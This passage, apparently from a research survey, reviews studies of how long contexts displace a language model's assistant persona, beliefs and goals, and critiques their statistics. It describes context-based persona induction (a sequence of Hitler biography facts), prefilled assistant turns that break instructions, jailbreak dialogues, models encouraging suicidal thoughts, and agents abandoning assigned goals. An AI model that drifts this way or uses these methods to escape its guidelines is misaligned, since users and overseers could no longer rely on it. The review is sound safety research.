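A long conversation can also displace the assistant persona, even when nobody has given the model a character to play. People who stress the power of context treat the persona as a guess, updated throughout the conversation, about what kind of text the model is producing. Post-training initially tilts that guess toward the assistant, but nothing keeps it there. As text of another kind accumulates, the model's replies come to resemble it, and each reply adds more of it. The departure should therefore last and grow as the conversation continues. Assigned characters would fade by the same process, as everyday requests accumulate.

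### Answers that change after ten rounds

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them a task, and then asked again with the text of the task still in the context. After ten rounds of debate with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of the questions. That figure counts every switch, however small the change of view. When GPT-5 instead rated its agreement from 0 to 100, its ratings moved an average of 29 points.

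The debates concerned moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In a variant, the other model tried to persuade using only facts. In two milder tasks, models either read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did research on the web, and they answered questions about political issues such as gun control before and after. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
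| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Models' answers to the debate questions were unusually easy to change. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused, and a nearly undecided model can change its answer under slight pressure. Some answers would also differ if a model were asked the same question twice in a row. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after research, so this noise must be low for those questions, but it could be higher for contested dilemmas. It also isn't obvious that a model should keep its opinion through ten rounds of argument.

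Reading is a better test of accumulated context because nobody is arguing with the model. The models' answers still tended to move toward the politics of the text. Masking up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to the survey topic had no consistent effect on this shift. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. A book's general outlook apparently matters more than its arguments on a specific topic such as gun control.

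More text did not always produce more change. With conservative books, the shifts generally kept growing from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive books the answers changed early or hardly at all. In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated answers within the first few rounds, while their choices of tools kept changing as the conversation went on. Geng and colleagues measured the models only right after the task, so we don't know whether the new answers would last through fifty ordinary requests.

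### Six facts about a life

A few lines of text can change who a model claims to be. In a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe filling a model's context with questions and first-person answers about the life of Adolf Hitler. One answer was "I was born in Austria near the German border." Each fact was harmless and not enough to identify him by itself. They then asked for the speaker's name, birthplace, year of birth and parents' names, asking each question 20 times in separate conversations.

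Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts and in nearly all of them after 15. Its answers to unrelated questions changed too. Another model rated those answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well they fit the values of a harmless assistant. The average fell from about 92 to about 53 on five questions, such as what Llama would do as ruler of the world, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions.

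The threshold of six facts varies with the model and the persona. Of the three open models that Berczi and colleagues compared, GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in at most about 90% of its answers, and its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80 even with 32 facts. But when the facts described the killer Terminator of the 1984 film, GPT-4.1 answered as that character 44% of the time after one fact, while Llama did so only about 30% of the time after 32.

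Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, however, produced essentially no new persona, even with 90 entries. Berczi and colleagues infer that a context can only lead a model to a persona that is well represented in its pretraining data. If so, a model that leaves one learned pattern can only move to another that it also learned in training.

Part of the effect may not depend on whose life the facts describe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced 32 facts about one person with 32 facts about various other people. In one comparison, the mixed facts had about three quarters of the effect of the originals (0.67 against 0.88) on how far a model favored views that people held historically. Mixed facts would be unlikely to lead a model to call itself Hitler, but they might account for some of the drop in alignment.

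### The belief-dynamics model, term by term

Berczi and colleagues fitted their results with the belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues, which builds on the posterior-odds formula. The full version adds a term for steering to the part given earlier:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

As before, b stands for the prior odds and is negative when the default is initially more likely. The last term replaces the likelihood ratio. Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples because, in earlier experiments, predictions improved as a power of the context's length.

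The term a·m, which is not in the plain formula, represents activation steering. Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden state while it runs. The strength of the steering is m, and a is how much the log odds change per unit of strength. Steering changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the context contains, so it works like a change to the prior.

A standard conversion turns log odds into a probability:

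P(persona) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Plotted against N^(1−α), this gives an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises steeply and levels off. The persona becomes more likely than the default when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented example with α at 0.5, steering that multiplied the odds by 10 would cut the crossover point from 129 tokens to 32.

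To test the model, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to statements as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. They fitted averages over many contexts, so a single conversation could deviate considerably.

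A good fit does not establish how strong the default was initially. Without steering, N* depends only on α and the ratio of b to γ. A strong default with strong evidence against it can therefore have the same threshold of six facts as a weak default with weak evidence against it. Telling them apart would require the whole curve or an independent estimate of the prior.

The formula also has no term for time or distance, and Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that supported the persona. More examples can only raise the odds, so the formula can't be used to predict what happens when the examples stop and the conversation changes subject. Berczi and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added ordinary assistant answers such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". These answers slowed the change to the new persona.

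In one version, the context contained equal numbers of assistant answers and facts about Hitler, with formatting tags around the Hitler facts only. Llama answered as Hitler when a question had the tags and stayed closer to its assistant persona when it did not. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. A context can therefore hold evidence for two personas at once, and a cue in the latest question determines which one the model adopts.

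### A position between assistant and character

Counting answers as Hitler's or the assistant's works for a sharp switch but misses gradual movement. Lu and colleagues built a measure for that from the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and had the models answer the same 240 questions in every role. They discarded replies in which a model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations (the numbers in its hidden state) over the rest to get a vector for each role. They also computed an average for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

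v = average as the default assistant − average over all roles

The position of a reply is how far its activations extend in this direction, and a higher value means a more assistant-like reply.

Any two sets of replies have somewhat different averages, so the subtraction alone would not show that the axis matters. Lu and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most and does not use information about which replies came from the assistant. The direction it found was similar to the axis in all three models, and the default assistant lay almost at one end of it.

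To track movement, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The tested models had no system prompt. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models moved only slightly and stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved far toward the other end. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user. In a separate conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted gradually and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

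Models tended to be more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn when a role had moved them further from the assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance did not always lead to harm. Angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon roles led to many more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. They converted each user message into a vector that represents its meaning and used it to predict the position of the reply. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

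If that is right, a model drifts in a therapy-like conversation largely because the user's messages become more personal, and a question about code should bring it back. The evidence is indirect, though. Users respond to what the model has told them, so the latest message reflects the earlier conversation too. The low figure for change is also unsurprising if successive messages are alike, because the model's position then hardly changes between replies and much of the change that remains is noise. A direct test would be to predict the position from both the latest message and the previous position.

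In one of their case studies, the model does return to its default. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. It moved far from the assistant persona and gave unethical advice. Requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually returned it to the assistant's range. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had consistently answered similar requests earlier. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". The odds account can explain this return without an attractor, because each request for an explanation is evidence that the model is playing an assistant.

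### Capping and the loose tether

Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit the movement. Activation capping puts a floor under the model's position by applying this rule at every token in several layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state, v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the floor. If the position is 7 and the floor is 10, the rule adds 3v and raises the position to 10. If the position is already above the floor, nothing changes.

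The researchers set the floor at about the assistant's average position and tested it on 1,100 prompts that ask for harmful advice in character. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. The researchers used these same tests to choose the floor and the layers, so the improvement on new prompts may be smaller. When they replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models suggested talking to other people where the originals had encouraged isolation.

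They conclude that post-training steers models toward the assistant but "only loosely tethers them to it". The therapy-like conversations suggest that any tether is loose, but it is harder to say whether there is one at all. Models stayed near the assistant when users asked for help with code, but those requests suited the assistant anyway. All three models are also much smaller than frontier models, and none used extended reasoning.

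It is also unclear whether the axis controls the assistant's manner or only tracks it. After Qwen 3 32B drifted in a coding session, Ding and colleagues steered it back along the axis. Its position on the axis recovered, but ratings of its answers got slightly worse. The technique may be the reason, because they steered a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed to cap several at once. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement, without assuming a single true assistant direction. The internal features it identifies as moving a model between assistant and storyteller also move it between assistant and role-play.

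### Probing a coding session from the side

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models close to the assistant, but Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions using their benchmark, *ContextEcho*. In their method, called snapshot-then-probe, they copy a recorded session up to some point, add an unrelated question, and discard the copy after the model answers. This resembles the dialogue conditioning that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used to study fading characters.

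For comparison, the same model answers the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates both answers from 0 to 3 for how well they fit the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is

Δ = score after filler − score after the real session

The main questions are about the model itself. A model asked for its favorite programming language scores 3 if it explains that it has no preferences and 0 if it enthusiastically picks Python.

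Ding and colleagues gave 23 models excerpts from 12 points in a single 9,643-step session of the coding agent Claude Code.

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
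| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83, except in one model, which had a gap of +1.00 but which the researchers tested at only one point. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. A small gap can be misleading because a model may have little assistant manner left to lose, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which already expressed preferences freely after the filler.

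Questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", produced very little drift, and questions with factual answers produced almost none. Most of the change was in how readily the models expressed preferences, experiences and feelings about the user. When the researchers asked for a single shell command and nothing else, the four Anthropic models also broke the format more often after the real session.

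These results may partly reflect the fact that Claude had written the transcript, so the other developers' models were continuing another model's writing. Ding and colleagues then collected 57 sessions, 25 of them recorded with OpenAI's Codex, from 29 donors. Qwen 3 32B drifted in every session, by 0.47 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by only 0.17 on average, and that figure ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges from different developers, so the size of the gap for this model is uncertain. The judges agreed, however, that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

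In the larger collection, the gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way into a session, and declined slightly afterward, which contradicts the idea that drift keeps growing. In the original session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same level within 25 steps. The gap lasted through thousands more steps but did not widen. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average.

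Excerpts from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history, so the models were responding to the general character of agentic coding text. A short sample was enough. This helps reconcile the result with the work on the Assistant Axis, because a model can act as an ordinary coding assistant and still describe itself differently. Lu and colleagues measured models while they were answering coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about tastes and feelings.

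Results from newer models are inconclusive. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, at +1.20, while the gap was +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6.

### Taking over another agent's history

In these coding sessions, only the model's manner was at stake. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether context can also displace a goal. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and had a system prompt that told them to maximize profit. News and messages from stakeholders urged them to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead. The measure of drift was

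drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in goal stocks − money in other stocks) / total budget

which is 0 when all the money follows the goal and 1 when none does.

Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift. The other models then continued one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting histories for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, generally invested as GPT-4o-mini had. With reasoning on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

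The result is harder to interpret because the new agents inherited a portfolio along with the history. In a related experiment where the goal changed partway through, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. It could also be a failure to undo a predecessor's purchases, and a more explicit instruction about existing holdings did remove GPT-5-mini's drift.

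In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the most severe cases first. When they took over a history in which the agent was already drifting from the assigned goal, all but Qwen3-235B recovered well. The task had fewer possible actions, and the agents could fix a bad queue by sorting it again. They returned to an assigned and rather unattractive goal, so a pull toward the models' usual values can't explain the recoveries.

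### When departure wins over return

The topic of a conversation matters partly because it determines which replies are normal. A request to fix code calls for an assistant's reply, while a late-night confession also resembles conversations between friends, which are common in pretraining data. But coding excerpts were enough to change what models claimed about their preferences, so the topic of the next question matters too.

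Who appears to be speaking in the context also matters. Berczi, Bigelow, Menon and their colleagues all supplied text that attributed the unusual behavior to the speaker whose part the model was to continue. Camassa and Shiller did this most directly, by inserting prewritten assistant turns that broke the user's instruction. When the instruction was to repeat a fixed word or sentence, only 6 of 13 models still followed it more than half the time after three such turns. Averaged over all lengths, the rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The same Llama model had adopted the persona of Hitler after a handful of facts, but in that case it had no instruction to do otherwise.

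Models followed their instructions less often when the inserted turns repeated fixed text (27% of the time) than when they were varied replies, such as translations or answers in a certain style (43%). Further tests on three models suggested that the variety itself made the difference, since varied replies that ignored the user's question were just as easy to resist as those that answered it. Extended reasoning also helped, raising GPT-5.2's rate with varied replies from 57% to 92%.

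Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on as before, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The models wrote these histories themselves, and one might expect that to make them follow the histories more closely. The experiment doesn't show whether it did, because it didn't include matching histories written by another model. A clean test would also compare the effect of the same text in the user's turns and in the assistant's.

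The last condition is whether the context keeps supplying evidence for the departure. Therapy-like conversations and coding sessions do so with nearly every turn, which may be why models did not recover in them. Qwen's information broker role faded once the user began asking for ordinary explanations. But a departure can sometimes last without new evidence. Ding and colleagues inserted their short exchange about being an AI without preferences into coding sessions. A hundred messages later, Claude Sonnet 5's answers still scored near the top of the scale, whereas the effect of a reminder about the session's original goal had mostly faded. The two insertions were similarly far back in the context, so distance alone can't explain the difference, although only the exchange about preferences nearly dictated the answers.

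## Is there a restoring force, and is the return sudden?

A model's output may return to its default because a restoring force pulls it back, or just because the premise's influence has been diluted. A restoring force, like the pull of a stretched spring, acts because the output has left the default, and it grows with the distance. Dilution can explain a return without such a force. In the attention-bias experiment, for instance, Xiang slowed the fading of a prompt by strengthening only the prompt. To test convincingly for a restoring force, an experimenter would push a model off its default, hold the premise's influence constant, and check whether the output still returned.

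### A slope fitted to eight turns

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that a restoring force exists. At each turn of a conversation, they gave the same history to the model they were testing and to GPT-4.1, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user kept making requests that conflicted with these instructions, such as adding a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

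They describe this with a recurrence model:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence; η is random variation; and δ is the effect of any reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g is negative above that level and positive below it, the divergence keeps returning to it.

To check for this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

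Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

A negative slope b means that the divergence tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one, which they interpret as a restoring force. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. In the table, R² is the proportion of variation in the changes that the line accounts for.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
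| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

Every slope is negative, but rolling a die gives a negative slope too. After a six, the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a one it is on average 2.5 higher, although nothing pulls the die toward the middle. In general, if the divergence at each turn is a fixed mean plus independent noise e, the change is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, and the slope is

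b = Cov(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, eₜ) / Var(eₜ) = −1

R² is then 0.5, because half of the variation in the changes comes from eₜ. Without reminders, Llama 3.1 70B has a slope of −1.05 and an R² of 0.49, almost exactly what pure noise would give.

A gradual pull would produce a slope between −1 and 0. For example, if 80% of each deviation carried over to the next turn, the slope would be −0.2. The slope of −2.44 makes even less sense as a restoring force, because it implies that each deviation comes back on the next turn with the opposite sign and 1.44 times the size, so the divergence would swing more and more widely.

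The GPT-4.1 rows are the most informative because they compare GPT-4.1 with itself. The model has no departure to return from, yet its slope is close to Llama 3.1 70B's.

Short series also bias the slope downward. Dongre and colleagues' rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they fitted each line to only seven points, the changes between eight turns. With so few points, a value above the series average is mostly followed by lower ones. Pure noise then gives an average slope of about −1.1. Even a random walk, which has no tendency to return anywhere, typically gives a slope of around −0.5.

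Even a better estimate of the slope would not show whether a model returns to its default, because the divergence is measured against GPT-4.1's predictions rather than the tested model's default. Suppose Llama drops the formal tone at turn 3 and writes in its usual manner from then on, while GPT-4.1 would have stayed formal. The divergence rises and then levels off, which looks like an equilibrium, even though Llama has fully returned to its default. If both models drop the formal tone, the divergence may not change at all.

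The results count against rapid, runaway drift, at least over eight turns. In a second task, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders also lowered the divergence there, by 6% to 12%, and raised another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals by 16% to 27%. But reminders can work whether or not there is a restoring force.

### Where models end up when they talk to themselves

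Another way to look for a pull is to let models talk for many turns and see where they end up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, one in favor and one against. They converted each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences reflected how a model wrote more than the topic.

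The debates started out alike and then diverged, and each model's final replies clustered in a separate region. The same thing happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". Repeat runs of some of the debates with different random seeds ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping also give each model a separation score. They take the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model and divide it by the spread of its own replies. All the scores are above 1, which they treat as a sign of separate regions. But that average squared distance always equals the sum of the two models' spreads and the squared distance between their centers:

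score = (own spread + other's spread + squared distance between centers) / own spread

The score is therefore above 1 for any two models and would be 2 if their regions were identical. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence than the scores that the regions differ.

A restoring force isn't needed to explain the separate regions either. Every debate on a topic began with the same statement, and as that statement lost influence, each model's own habits would have become more visible.

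Debates between different models come closer to testing for a restoring force, because each model pushes the other away from where it would have gone. On average, the final replies of two different models were 24% closer together than they would have been if each had debated itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner, where 0 means it stayed in its own region and 1 means it reached its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most (0.67) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least (0.27).

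These figures are probably too high, for much the same reason that the regression slopes are misleading. The researchers measured both the model's movement and the direction of its partner from the same reply, the one that ended the model's debate with itself. If that reply was unusually far from the partner, a typical reply would look like movement toward the partner even if the partner had no influence. The 24% figure does not have this problem. Models that debated Claude Haiku also changed in style, commenting more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does when it debates a copy of itself. So the influence seems to be real, and any restoring force was too weak to cancel it within 20 turns.

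The assigned positions in these debates are premises, and each model's position without a role can serve as its default. Without roles, the models settled at different levels of support. When they debated a different model and had to argue for or against a topic, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive. Either a pull toward the default or 20 turns of counterarguments could explain some of this softening.

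### Paraphrases of paraphrases

Repeated paraphrasing provides clearer evidence of stability. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The models began to alternate between two versions instead of drifting further and further from the original wording. GPT-4o mini, for example, switched between saying that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

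The researchers measured how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. For English sentences, the average ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. The cycles persisted when the researchers varied the prompt, alternated between four models, or made the sampling more random. In one test, they altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the similarity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. If these changes had accumulated, the similarity should have fallen much more, so the process seems to undo many of them.

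A restoring force would have this effect, but the text is not pulled toward a default in the sense used here, because the pair of versions it ends in depends on the starting text. The task also makes a cycle more likely. A paraphrase has to differ from the current version, and the previous version is a natural sentence that already does. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps. They also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which favors repetition. Picking one at random instead weakened the cycles.

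### Pushing a model and letting go

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini continue a text for 30 steps and, partway through, inserted a passage meant to steer it in a different direction. He grouped the texts into clusters by similarity and counted a run as an escape if the passage moved it out of its original cluster and it was still outside at the end.

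With a 400-token passage, 36% of runs escaped when the context held only the latest 12,000 characters, compared with about 50% when it held the full history. The passage usually dropped out of the shorter context before the end, which is a simple explanation for many of the returns. With the full history and a 1,500-token passage, 96% of runs left their cluster at first and 75% to 80% were still outside at the end, so only about one run in five came back while the passage remained in the context.

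Even these figures include a lot of chance. When Kaplanski ran the same prompt twice without inserting anything, the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

The default is easier to identify when it is a model's answer to a factual question. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer over several turns and then withdraw the pressure. One test gave Mistral 7B a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After the user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages, the wrong answer was still 66 percentage points more probable than in a conversation without pressure.

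Shnaidman tested seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions, which makes 14 combinations. Retractions by the user, stronger instructions and requests to check the answer each restored the model's normal behavior in only two or three combinations. Deleting the user's pressure restored it in all 14, as expected, because that leaves an ordinary conversation. In a further test on five combinations, deleting some of the pressure helped, but the models returned fully to normal only when all of it was deleted.

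In these fairly small models, the wrong claims kept their influence for as long as they stayed in the context. If what the models had learned pulled them strongly back to their defaults, removing the pressure should usually have been enough for them to return.

### Recovery while the disturbance continues

The most direct test is to keep disturbing a model's internal state while it answers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and at every token they strengthened an internal feature for an unrelated topic. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's hidden states into many components that people can often interpret. They set the strength so that the models' first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

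In one example, the feature concerned body positions, and Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama restarted explicitly in 7.4% of its 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of all responses its last attempt was better than its first. For four smaller models, the second figure was below 1%. These counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss any silent recoveries.

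McKenzie and colleagues then found 26 features that responded differently when an answer did not match its question, and disabled them while the steering continued. The proportion of responses with more than one attempt fell by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happen when they are disabled. The controls rule out several simpler explanations.

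| Control | Result | Explanation it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | No restarts in 7,892 responses | The models often restart anyway |
| Disabling 26 random features with similar activity | Successful restarts at 4.2% instead of 3.8% | Disabling any active features reduces restarts |
| 20 new questions on other subjects | Successful restarts at 5.0%, and 30% to 45% fewer with the features disabled | The features matter only for the original questions |
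| Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia articles | Successful restarts at 3.6% | The effect depends on the sparse autoencoder |

Another control shows that off-topic text in its own answer is enough to make the model restart, even when there is no steering to detect. The researchers turned steering off and gave Llama the off-topic beginning of a steered answer as if Llama had written it. Llama restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on similar questions.

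How the model then stays on topic is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Ordinary continuations scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and text after Llama's own restarts scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. Selection may account for some of the rest, because the researchers included only successful restarts.

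This is the best evidence that a model can work against a disturbance that is still active. But Llama returned to the user's question, which was in its context, rather than to what it would have written without that question. The same tendency could help a model keep to an unusual premise. Successful restarts were also rare, appearing in fewer than 4% of responses.

### A jump or a slide

We cannot infer from the speed of a return whether there is a restoring force. A weak force could act slowly, and a predictor without one can switch quickly just by updating its odds. The belief-dynamics account describes Llama's adoption of a new persona after about six facts as this kind of switch.

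An exploratory experiment tested Llama 3.1 70B in 26 long dialogues. In 14 of them the model had an instruction never to use contractions, and the other 12 were attempts to make it break its safety rules. The model eventually gave way in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these the change appeared sudden, most often around turn 10.

However, the hidden states in this experiment come from every fifth turn, so a change spread over four turns would also look like a jump. Because a reply either contains a contraction or does not, the first violation will seem sudden even if its probability has been rising for many turns. All 12 safety dialogues ended in failure, so there were no successful ones to compare them with.

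Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found a split that comes much earlier, at the first word of an answer. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, 61 prompts and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two true and two false continuations. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, in 3 runs and with Yangon, the former capital, in 17.

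The true and false runs had the same prompt, so they were identical until the first token was generated. Right after that token, their predictions differed sharply for nearly all the prompts, with no gradual separation. This is unsurprising when the first word is the answer, because once "Yangon" is in the context, the model goes on to describe Yangon.

Akarlar also tested whether the split is reversible by copying hidden states from one run into another. Copying from a run with a false answer into a run with a true one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction made it true in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that it is easy to push a model into a false answer and hard to bring it back to a true one.

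The comparison is less informative than it looks. When the model answered the same prompts again without any intervention, it was right only 10.4% of the time, so false answers must have been common anyway. Akarlar does not report their usual rate, and the 87.5% might be only slightly higher. Each figure also comes from the best of 28 layers, with 24 trials per layer.

The two experiments differ in timing. The model in the long dialogues kept to its premise for several turns, while Akarlar's model committed itself at once. Both results would follow if every reply carried some risk of a slip, and each slip made further slips more likely by staying in the context. A model could then keep to its premise for many turns before losing it within a single turn.

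The agent that stopped being Paul failed about as often after one heartbeat as after 15, so accumulated text does not explain every sudden change.

### How averages turn jumps into slopes

Most of the evidence for gradual fading consists of averages over many conversations, and averages can hide jumps. Suppose that a model follows an instruction perfectly until it breaks it, never follows it again, and has a 10% chance of breaking it at each turn. No single conversation shows a gradual decline, but the average after t turns is

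average adherence = 0.9ᵗ

If a tenth of the conversations still following the changed premise suddenly return to the default at each turn, average adherence falls smoothly to 59% after 5 turns, 35% after 10 and 12% after 20. The average would follow the same curve if every conversation instead lost a tenth of its remaining adherence at each turn, but the individual scores would differ. After 10 turns of gradual fading, every conversation would score 35%, whereas with sudden returns, 35% of them would score 100% and the rest would score zero.

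If a model is more likely to return to its defaults in some conversations than in others, those conversations tend to change first. The average then falls quickly at first and more slowly later, which can look like the power-law decay in Xiang's measurements even if every change is sudden. So the falling averages for constraints over 50 turns, or for the symptoms of simulated students, do not show that any single conversation changed gradually.

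Averaging over models has the same effect. In Ding and colleagues' coding session, some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all, so their average would show a gradual drift that might not match any of them.

Another method is to record when each conversation first breaks, as medical researchers record when patients relapse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this method, called survival analysis, to conversations in which users try to make a model contradict itself. It relates the risk of a break at each turn to measures such as how much the user's latest message differs from the one before. This method preserves the timing of each break, but it requires a clear definition of a break, and if adherence fades gradually, any cutoff will make the change look sudden.

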